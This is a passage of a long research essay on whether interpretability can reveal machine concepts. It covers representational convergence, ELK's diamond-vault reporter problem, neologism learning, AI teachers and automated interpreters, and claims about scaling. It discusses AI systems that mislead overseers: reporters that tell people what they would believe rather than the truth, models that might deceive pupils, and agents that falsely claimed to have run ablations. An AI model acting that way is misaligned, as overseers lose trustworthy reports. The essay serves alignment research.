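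Comparing two networks takes some care, because their activations don't share any axes. One may represent an item by 768 numbers and another by 4,096. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each network treats as similar. For a picture with a caption, they found the *k* most similar pictures according to a vision model and the *k* most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists:

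score = average over all items of (shared neighbours / k)

If a picture of a lighthouse and its caption have two of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. They then compared vision and language models on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

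Most of these comparisons are between networks, but one compares networks with people. Language models arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, although the models have learned about colour only from text. Huh and colleagues obtained a similar arrangement from how often colours appear together in photographs.

They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and each of these belongs to only one event. In that world, two pictures occur near each other exactly as often as their descriptions do. Certain networks learn to make the similarity between two items *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

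log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is how often the items occur together and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. Vision and language networks of this kind would therefore arrive at the same similarities. In the real world, a photograph has many possible captions, and most captions would fit many photographs. Huh and colleagues accept that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or a sentence what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

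*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the reference to Plato. A statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

### What the similarity scores show

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways larger networks can look similar by accident. Some similarity measures rise when the network has many dimensions and the test has few items, and the paper's widest case had eight times as many dimensions as items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for networks with 24 and 32 layers is the highest of 768 scores.

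To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs many times so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match each time. They took the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the real score *s*:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

The correction turns a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 into 0.17. It lowered the correlation between alignment and a language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, which compares all the similarities between items at once. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are close together, but not on how close they are.

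Even that agreement is coarser than it sounds. The original test used only 1,024 image-caption pairs, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave*. If the collection contains just two cars, both networks will match them because there is no closer match. In a larger collection, a vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

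Agreement remained stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, with the test always using the nearest 1% of items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about the same fraction, so Koepke and colleagues think the original results, and the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found, reflect broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at between 100 and 250 words.

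Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continued the original trend. The newer models partly did so on two benchmarks of general language ability. But on tests of reasoning and knowledge, they were no more aligned with vision models than the strongest models in the original trend, despite being more capable.

The latest test, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), separates the relations between items from the distances between them. It connects all the items in each network's representation by the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two networks share. This measure covers the whole collection, and after calibration it also rose with the networks' capacity. As recently as May 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* described the trend as limited to nearest neighbours.

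When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the links to match, alignment weakened and the trend flattened. Some of this is built into the measure. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two networks and τ is now the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 20 per cent, the link keeps 83 per cent of its weight at their most tolerant setting, where τ is 1. At the middle setting, where τ is 0.01, it keeps practically none. Networks could therefore agree quite well about distances and still fail the stricter tests.

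The results support convergence on broad groupings, such as cars and boats, more strongly than on finer ones. Two networks that disagree on the finer groupings may both still be using human concepts, since people group cars by pose for some purposes and by make for others. Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals that live in the same place but perceive different parts of it, such as a tick that senses warmth and a bat that hears echoes.

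Researchers also can't use similarity scores to determine what a representation stands for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a detector responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might stand for "horse" and sometimes make mistakes, or for "horse or cow in the dark" and never make any. A second network with an identical detector would match it perfectly, but researchers still couldn't tell from the match which description is right. The paper suggests studying how a system uses a representation in its tasks.

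### The same features in different models

Researchers can also compare features one at a time. Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form across different networks, a claim known as universality. They had found curve detectors in several image networks, but described the evidence as anecdotal. If the claim holds, researchers who explain a feature in one model can expect to find it in others. But curves and edges are useful for almost any image task, so networks that share them may not share more abstract features.

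A recent test on language models reports almost complete agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Mamba-130m. Unlike the usual transformer, this model compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. They compared its 12,288 features with 32,768 features from Pythia-70m, a small transformer, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest

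overlap = tokens where both are active / tokens where at least one is active

and counted it as aligned if the overlap exceeded 0.35. By this standard, 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features were aligned.

The number is much less impressive than it looks. No overlap exceeded 0.41, which is about what two features would have if each were active on 100 tokens and they shared 58 of them. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores, and each score is the best of 32,768 attempts. They also had no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features would overlap by about 0.35 if each were active on just over half of all tokens. Features in a sparse autoencoder should be much rarer than that, but the comparison still needs a baseline to rule out chance.

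Nagaraj and colleagues gave the label "Alien / Structural" to the least aligned feature, which responds to the slashes in web addresses. A feature that one network has and another lacks can therefore be familiar to people. Two networks can also share a feature that no person recognises.

### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that an AI is not built from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He applied this to GPT-3, whose contents he thought would translate poorly into human thought even if researchers could see what lay behind its numbers.

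The wide form of the claim has held up badly for language models, since dictionaries for later and larger models contain many familiar concepts. But researchers haven't explained a large part of these models, and that part could still be as strange as Yudkowsky expected.

His stronger argument is that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to human understanding. Scientists writing a paper only have to copy down the results of their experiment. A model that predicts the next number in their table would do best if it understood the experiment better than they did. Training on human data can therefore reward concepts that no human has, although current models may rarely learn them.

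A 2019 experiment on image networks gives a clearer example. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT changed ordinary photographs very slightly, so that an existing network assigned each one to a different category chosen at random. A photograph of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the network might now classify it as a cat. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered photographs, using the first network's answers as labels, which would have looked random to a person.

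The new network then classified 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, while guessing among the ten categories would score 10 per cent. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that real cats and dogs also have but people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues called these non-robust features, because small changes to a picture can reverse them.

The networks relied on different properties of the pictures from those that people use, so their concepts differed from human ones, at least if a concept is the set of things that a detector responds to. But the networks also converged with one another. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues explained this by the networks having learned the same non-robust features, which people couldn't see. These features may be unfamiliar only in the way that ultraviolet light is, which people can't see but can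 detect with instruments and understand.

Training that rewards results removes another reason to expect human concepts. A model that imitates text has to represent what people write about, but a model rewarded only for correct answers can use any method that produces them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described R1-Zero, a model trained largely this way, in January 2025. Its written reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell slightly. However, a bilingual reader can follow a mix of Chinese and English, so the mixing is a difference in style. AlphaZero, which also learned from results, is better evidence about concepts.

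A model may also stop writing out its reasoning in words. In late 2024, researchers at Meta trained a small language model to use its final activations as its next input instead of choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, whereas a list of hundreds of numbers can carry far more. On some logic puzzles, the model seemed to represent several possible next steps at once, which a written sentence can't easily do. This is again a difference in the style of computation, because each step was an ordinary logical inference.

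Reasoning in activations could still make new concepts more likely, because intermediate thoughts would not need names. It would also leave researchers without a written record in which they might have noticed an unfamiliar concept.

### Beyond human data

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from networks trained on similar human data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, in which people wrote about things that mattered to them, and image collections consist largely of photographs that people chose to take. Networks trained on similar data could form similar concepts even if other concepts described the world equally well. Their agreement therefore shows little about which concepts they would form for subjects the data leaves out.

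Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They suggest that researchers may have pushed AI systems toward human-like representations by trying to imitate human reasoning and performance. They also limit their argument to systems that must do many tasks well. A system that only predicts protein structures might use effective shortcuts that don't help other systems.

Networks that learn from an environment instead of from text provide a somewhat more independent test. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. It reports evidence that models of the same environment converge, within limits that depend on their architecture. This suggests that networks can converge without learning from human writing, but these models still shared an environment, and their convergence with one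 another doesn't show that they converge on human concepts.

The more informative comparison would be between independently trained systems that outperform people at the same task, such as two protein models with different architectures. If both had a feature that matched no known biology, the feature would be less likely to be an accident of one training run, though it could still come from a flaw in shared training data. Biologists would have a better reason to study it in the laboratory, but they would still have to work out what it represents, and finding it in a third model wouldn't make that easier.

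## Carrying machine concepts over to people: translators, new words, teaching and AI interpreters

If two protein models share a feature that matches no known biology, someone or something still has to explain it to biologists. Researchers have proposed training a translator, giving the concept a new word, having the model teach it, and leaving the interpretation to other AI systems. The study with four grandmasters seems to have come closest so far to showing that people can learn a machine's concept.

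### A translator for the diamond vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

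Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief steal the diamond while a hacked camera keeps showing it in place. The predictor can predict this footage correctly only by modeling what the thief does to the camera, so that information is probably somewhere in its activations. Christiano and colleagues call it latent knowledge.

To get at this knowledge, developers could attach a reporter that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases people can't judge.

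Training could produce at least two very different reporters. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

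| Case | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, and both reporters give the same answers in those cases, so more labels of this kind don't distinguish the reporters. If people labelled the third case by watching the footage, they would write "yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

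The diamond is an ordinary concept, but human concepts may not cover how the predictor represents the room or how the thief fools the camera. Ajeya Cotra explained in a comment on *ARC's first technical report* that a solution should still work if people couldn't understand how the diamond disappeared, as long as they could understand that it had. A direct translator would therefore let people ask a machine with alien concepts questions in human terms, but it wouldn't teach them the machine's concepts.

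### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues tested each training method on paper by looking for a conceivable case in which it would produce a bad reporter. One plausible case was enough to reject a method, because they wanted a solution that would work however capable the predictor became.

One idea is to have a human operator tamper with the vault and then label the result, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. A viewer might check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and conclude that all is well. Training would then penalise a reporter that copies the viewer. But a reporter that checks all 100 flaws would pass and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

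AI assistants could help people learn that physics and label harder cases. But learning to predict something may take much less compute than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does, which might take far more compute to train. The predictor could then keep making predictions that the assistants could not yet explain.

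Another approach is to penalise complex reporters. This might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator needs only something like a dictionary, while the simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the vault. But the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, while the model of a person stays the same size, so at some point the dictionary becomes the more complicated of the two. The penalty would therefore help most when the predictor's concepts are similar to human ones and people have the least need for a translator.

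The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal to reward reporters for giving different answers in two situations that look identical on camera. A human simulator that sees only the footage can't do this. But the answers may differ without being true, since a reporter might earn the reward by changing an irrelevant detail.

None of this shows that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* objects to the assumption that a reporter can be honest only if its training rewards honesty perfectly in every situation. Rewards strengthen particular computations inside a network, and imperfect rewards might still strengthen honest ones. The objection is fair, but experiments would have to test whether training produces an honest reporter, and those so far have mostly involved questions that people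 can answer.

### Translators since 2021

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a language model's knowledge without any human labels. They presented each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looked for a direction in the activations that assigned the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalizes the trivial solution of giving both a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

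Truth has this structure, but so do people's beliefs. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the room also rejects the claim that it isn't, so a human simulator would pass the test. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the method could detect the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the truth.

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a later research programme, which starts from the view that the usual approach amounts to asking the model what it thinks. In one experiment, researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever a prompt contained the name Bob. Using linear probes fitted to other prompts, they could usually still recover the right answer from the middle layers. This is encouraging evidence that a model's knowledge can survive in its activations when its output is wrong, although people already knew the right answers to these questions.

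Newer translators produce text. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Why I'm excited about meta models for interpretability* warns that an oracle might learn only a superficial reading, and that this would be hard to detect because nobody knows the right answers to the questions that matter most. The natural language autoencoder avoids one of the vault's problems, since the main stage of its training doesn't reward agreement with human labels, but its descriptions can still be false. Researchers don't yet seem to have shown that any of these tools would give accurate answers in a case like the hacked camera.

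### Training a new word

People often invent a word when they need to talk about something unfamiliar. Hewitt and colleagues proposed doing the same for machine concepts, partly because familiar labels encourage researchers to see familiar things. Labeling a neuron "sentiment" makes it seem that its function is already known, while a made-up word would remind everyone that they still have to find out. People can also use a new word in ordinary sentences, combining it with other words or negating it.

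Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new word. Each training prompt contained an ordinary question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. Training raised the probability of responses that showed the chosen concept and lowered the probability of the model's usual responses. For each of seven simple concepts, the team used 700 questions with three responses apiece.

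The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant. To check its answer, they replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description and measured whether the responses still changed the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The percentages below show how far each version moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
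|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| One-sentence answers | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusals | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The new words worked very well, except the one for long answers, and the longer descriptions worked nearly as well. This is surprising because Gemma had seen only examples of the behaviour, with no explanation. For wrong answers, one description mentioned "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

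But for the longer descriptions, Gemma only answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini, turned the answers into a description. Gemini could therefore base the description on how Gemma behaved in its answers as well as on what Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which Gemma used more often in its answers.

The synonyms need even more caution. Training had to start from the embedding of an existing word, "accurate" for short answers and "single" for wrong ones. Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer concept included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself, and those for the wrong-answer concept included "small", "tiny" and "little". These look more like words related to the starting words than descriptions of the concepts.

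People had also chosen all seven concepts, so the experiment tested whether a machine could learn human concepts, whereas conceptual reach requires people to learn machine concepts. In an earlier and much smaller experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for Gemma's concept of a good response, using answers that Gemma had rated. Asking for an extremely good response in this sense produced an effusive recipe for tiramisu, and asking for the reverse produced a refusal to give one. The word captured some of Gemma's concept, but not much, since Gemma rated the two kinds of response 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average.

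In a more impressive case, the new word stood for responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. No person has a clear idea of what makes a response probable to Gemini. Gemma produced such responses 28 per cent of the time when the prompt included five examples, and 67 per cent of the time when it used the new word. People could use this word to request something they couldn't have described. They still wouldn't know what makes those responses probable, and the study didn't test whether using the word would help them find out.

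### Asking for a "lack" answer

The oddest result came from an informal experiment with a new word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so this unrelated word closed about 65 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual length and theirs. Its lack recipe for tiramisu, for example, listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and ended with an instruction to repeat. Gemini 2.5 Flash had never seen the new token, but asking it for a lack answer also cut its median response, from 37 sentences to 4.

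Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the concept it expresses, brevity, is human, but people wouldn't use or understand the word in this way. Conversely, "detailed" is a sensible synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking Gemma for a detailed answer didn't make its responses any longer.

Plug-in evaluation is seriously limited because it measures how a description affects a model. The description "lack" scores well even though it would tell a person almost nothing. A translation of an unfamiliar concept could also pass without helping people understand it.

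### Machines as teachers

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both papers about new words and on the grandmaster study, wants machines to teach their concepts to people. In Vygotsky's terms, the grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's concepts with help, but they had to learn from puzzles that didn't adapt to their mistakes.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model hold a long conversation with a person, keep track of what that person understands, and take the initiative in explaining itself. Its example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, the system could introduce a word such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles at the right level and answer questions. This kind of teaching might have helped the grandmaster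 who found one of AlphaZero's moves but missed part of the plan behind it.

The proposal is still mostly a vision, and it assumes that a model can explain itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't explain why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers, who form correct sentences easily but struggle to teach the rules. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is more encouraging, because it found that a small amount of extra training enabled models to describe some of their own internal features faithfully. But this training requires a way to score the model's explanations, and researchers have none for a concept that nobody understands.

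A model might also mislead its pupil on purpose. Kim and colleagues think methods that inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. They also suggest combining inspection with conversation, much as neurosurgeons talk to a patient who is awake during an operation. Researchers would alter the model's activations while it explained what was changing, and a deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what they could see.

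Evaluating a teacher takes a lot of resources because each pupil asks different questions and so gets a different lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in pupils during development. That would take far fewer resources, but a stand-in might learn from explanations that mean nothing to a person, as Gemini did with "lack".

### AI systems as interpreters

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger calls the decline that Olah expected beyond human level "an artifact of using a human overseer", which an amplified overseer might avoid. An amplified overseer is usually a person whose AI assistants split a problem into smaller and smaller parts until the person can judge each one.

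Dividing a task among assistants could work well for oversized concepts. If 40,000 weighted gene readings define a group of patients, 400 assistants could check 100 weights each, and others could combine the results to establish whether a patient belonged to the group. But the person in charge still might not know what the patients had in common. The team would have understood more than any unaided person could, without any person having learned the concept. Whether Hubinger is right therefore depends on whether the overseer is the team or the person.

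tsogt's more recent *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026) gives the main role to the AI, arguing that weaker models can interpret larger ones because the Platonic representation hypothesis is right. If networks represent the world in similar ways, as the hypothesis holds, a small model may already have much of what it needs to make sense of a large one. tsogt illustrates this with a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a secret word using only 33 permitted words, which is often easy for words such as chocolate or salt.

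But the partner already knows what chocolate is. Someone who had never encountered it might guess only "sweet food", and the game would be much harder if the secret were a concept from quantum mechanics. Agreement between models helps a weak interpreter with the concepts it shares with the stronger model, but the difficult cases are concepts only the stronger model has. The agreement researchers have measured so far is mostly about broad groupings.

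*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a model explained its own computations better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. If this holds for frontier models, the best interpreter of a model may be the model itself, though people would least want to trust its explanations without checking them.

Early results in automated interpretation were discouraging too. In 2023, OpenAI used one model to describe another's neurons, and using a stronger model to write the descriptions raised their scores only slowly. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that the scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. But AI agents that could run experiments have since written useful descriptions of neurons in a much larger model, though mostly of neurons for familiar things.

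Newer proposals rely even more on experiments. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes the research group Transluce's plan to train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on one model. After further training on tasks with verified answers, the system would answer questions such as whether the model has an objective that its own answers wouldn't reveal. Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a scenario in which a family doctor spots a mistaken assumption in a model's answer. An AI agent would turn the doctor's correction into a hypothesis about the model's internal parts, find the parts responsible and change them.

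People would still have to check the agents' work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some agents claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their explanations when their code showed they hadn't. The talk argues that automating interpretability won't help much unless researchers also automate at least some of its evaluation, and that they don't yet know how to evaluate the evaluators.

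### Checking a translation that nobody can follow

Nobody can check the translation of a machine-only concept against the original, as a bilingual reader can with a poem, because no person knows the original concept. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, beginning with a test of whether the translator is responding to anything real.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons, it found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues note that interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and argue that researchers should test each explanation against specific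 alternatives. A translator fails this test if it describes a random network as convincingly as a trained one. But a translator could pass and still replace every unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one.

Prediction is a stronger test. Kim and colleagues suggest asking people after a lesson whether the concept applies to new examples, and comparing their answers with the machine's. The examiner doesn't need to understand the concept, so this could work even if the concept is new to everybody.

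People may learn a cue that usually goes with the concept instead of the concept itself. If the two agree in 95 per cent of cases, someone who has learned only the cue will get every answer right in about 36 per cent of 20-question tests. Researchers could look for examples where the two disagree, but they would first have to guess what the cue is. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the translation was wrong, the lesson was poor, or people can't learn the concept at all.

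Researchers can also test a translator's description of a direction in the activations by strengthening that direction. If the description is correct, the model's behaviour should change in the ways the description implies. A successful intervention is good evidence, and it is much harder to fake than a plausible description. But people can derive predictions from a description only to the extent that they understand it. Interventions can also fail in the most important case, as the vault example shows. Once the thief has hacked the camera, the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so changing the predictor's representation of the diamond might have no visible effect. Researchers then couldn't use the footage to confirm that they had found the right representation.

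When people can't judge an answer themselves, they can ask several interpreters. Suppose two AI interpreters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82 per cent of questions and be wrong on only 1.2 per cent of those. If they make the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

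Interpreters' mistakes may rarely be independent. Two human simulators would agree about the hacked camera, since both would report what a person would believe. The convergence that tsogt relies on makes this worse, because the more alike two networks are, the less their agreement proves, though one may find it easier to interpret the other. Interpreters that use different methods, such as a dictionary, a probe and a natural language autoencoder, would check each other better than several copies of one method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings about Claude in this way. But all these methods could miss the same concept if people had to recognise it in every tool's output.

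Christiano and colleagues offer a more optimistic thought experiment, in which aliens give people the code for a simulation of our universe. Working out the universe's laws from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but people with the code might need only a few years to see which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. Once they found the right match, so much would make sense that they could hardly doubt it. Something similar happened on a tiny scale when researchers recognised trigonometry in the network that learned modular addition. But Christiano and colleagues weren't satisfied with the idea, because they couldn't describe how people would recognise the right match in every case.

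For now, researchers could test translators and teachers on concepts that some people have and others lack. A machine could teach chess club players an idea that only grandmasters know, and grandmasters could then judge whether the players had understood it or had only picked up a cue. Success would be evidence that the method can convey difficult concepts. But to rely on it for concepts that no human expert understands, researchers would have to assume that it keeps working where they can no longer check it, and a human simulator would also pass every test they can check.

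## The step from engineering scale to conceptual reach, premise by premise

In public statements about interpretability, people often seem to expect that because the methods worked on a small model and then on a much larger one, they will also work on future systems that nobody can check yet. Hardly anyone has written this argument out in full, and some of the statements quoted in support of it are more careful than people assume.

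### What people said between 2023 and 2025

In October 2023, after training dictionaries on a one-layer model, Anthropic wrote that for the first time it considered "the next primary obstacle" to interpreting large language models to be "engineering rather than science". The claim covered large language models, not systems that outperform people, and "next" left room for later obstacles. The researchers' technical account described one of these. Even with a perfect dictionary, someone would have to turn many microscopic findings into an overall picture of the model. The researchers thought AI might do some of this work, but doubted that people would be happy to leave that understanding to AI.

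So Anthropic expected the methods to carry over from small models to large ones, but did not extend that expectation to superhuman systems. Some readers overestimated the result. In a blog entry titled *8th October 2023*, Willison (2023) wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made "a major breakthrough" with large language models. His comment is directly above a quotation in which Anthropic described the models as small.

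In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked whether the methods would work on large models or whether something would prevent it, either "pragmatic questions of engineering or more fundamental differences in how large models operate". Their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet showed that neither kind of obstacle stopped the methods from working, at least at one layer of one model. But a fundamental difference between small and large language models is not the same as a difference between human and machine concepts, and they drew no conclusion about the latter. They also wrote that some of the remaining problems were "deeply fundamental challenges that require novel research to address". For example, they didn't know what a correct dictionary would be.

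Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic’s SAE Research Circa May*, thought the paper oversold its results anyway. Casper accused it of "Motte and Bailey" claims, in which a writer can defend a modest statement while readers take away a bold one. One example is "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", which is true if some of the features are interpretable but could easily lead a reader to conclude that the models themselves are interpretable.

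The boldest claim came from outside the field. In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes the responses. Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim at a Senate forum, admitted when pressed that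 it wasn't true.

The claim mattered because it was an argument against regulation. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told senators that predictions of disaster "with minimal or no data" could lead to misguided rules. Andreessen Horowitz declared the problem solved for the models of 2023; it didn't infer from success on existing systems that interpretability would succeed on future ones. It also didn't say which advancements it had in mind, and at the time Anthropic's published dictionaries covered a one-layer network.

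Casper suspected that Anthropic's publicity was partly responsible. Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done and that the error was Andreessen Horowitz's own. Casper called these points basically fair, but still expected claims like the one about sparse autoencoders to contribute to such misconceptions. That claim can't have misled Andreessen Horowitz, since it appeared six months after the statement to Biden.

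Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, came closer to making the full argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He said the company's goal was for interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected that interpretability, on its current trajectory, would become a reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI" within five to ten years, much as doctors use an MRI scan.

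Amodei's hedges are mostly about time and quantity. He worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up, and wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Sonnet, when even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. Thirty million is about 3 per cent of a billion, and excluding dead features lowers the share to about 1 per cent. He didn't discuss whether very advanced systems would use concepts that people lack. His closest remark was that people often struggle to understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins, and he thought interpretability could help with this.

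He therefore extended a trend to systems far more capable than current ones, but he did so as a bet, and his conclusion fell short of full understanding, much as a scan can show that a patient has a tumour without showing why it grew. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been close to the 2027 goal in September 2026. That month, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, as writing that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

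Journalists have mostly covered these results as steps towards opening the black box. In Deccan Herald's *AI’s black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, Jacob Andreas of MIT cautiously described the Sonnet dictionaries as a hopeful sign that large-scale interpretability might be possible. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, reported on the company's circuit research, whose graphs had given satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts. Some readers of Cammarata's 2026 essay likewise mistook a figure about single neurons for one about whole models.

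### The argument written out

None of these people stated the whole argument, but it would go roughly like this:

1. Interpretability methods run on frontier models.
2. What they find there is understandable.
3. The trend from small models to large ones will continue to superhuman ones.
4. So the methods will make superhuman systems understandable.

The claim that the methods run on frontier models is true of single-layer dictionaries, which teams have trained for models with a trillion parameters. But "the methods" means different things at different steps of the argument. The most persuasive explanations of how a language model reaches its answers come from attribution graphs, which researchers have mostly used on short prompts and smaller models. The conclusion requires a method that explains most of what a system does, and nobody has one for any large model. It is a mistake to assume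 that one method has both the scale of the dictionaries and the explanatory power of the graphs.

### Readable findings and readable models

The evidence that the features are understandable depends on which ones people see. Templeton and colleagues introduced their dictionaries with four features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science. They chose these four because they were easy to interpret, and warned readers that they weren't representative. They also examined a random sample, which is much better evidence.

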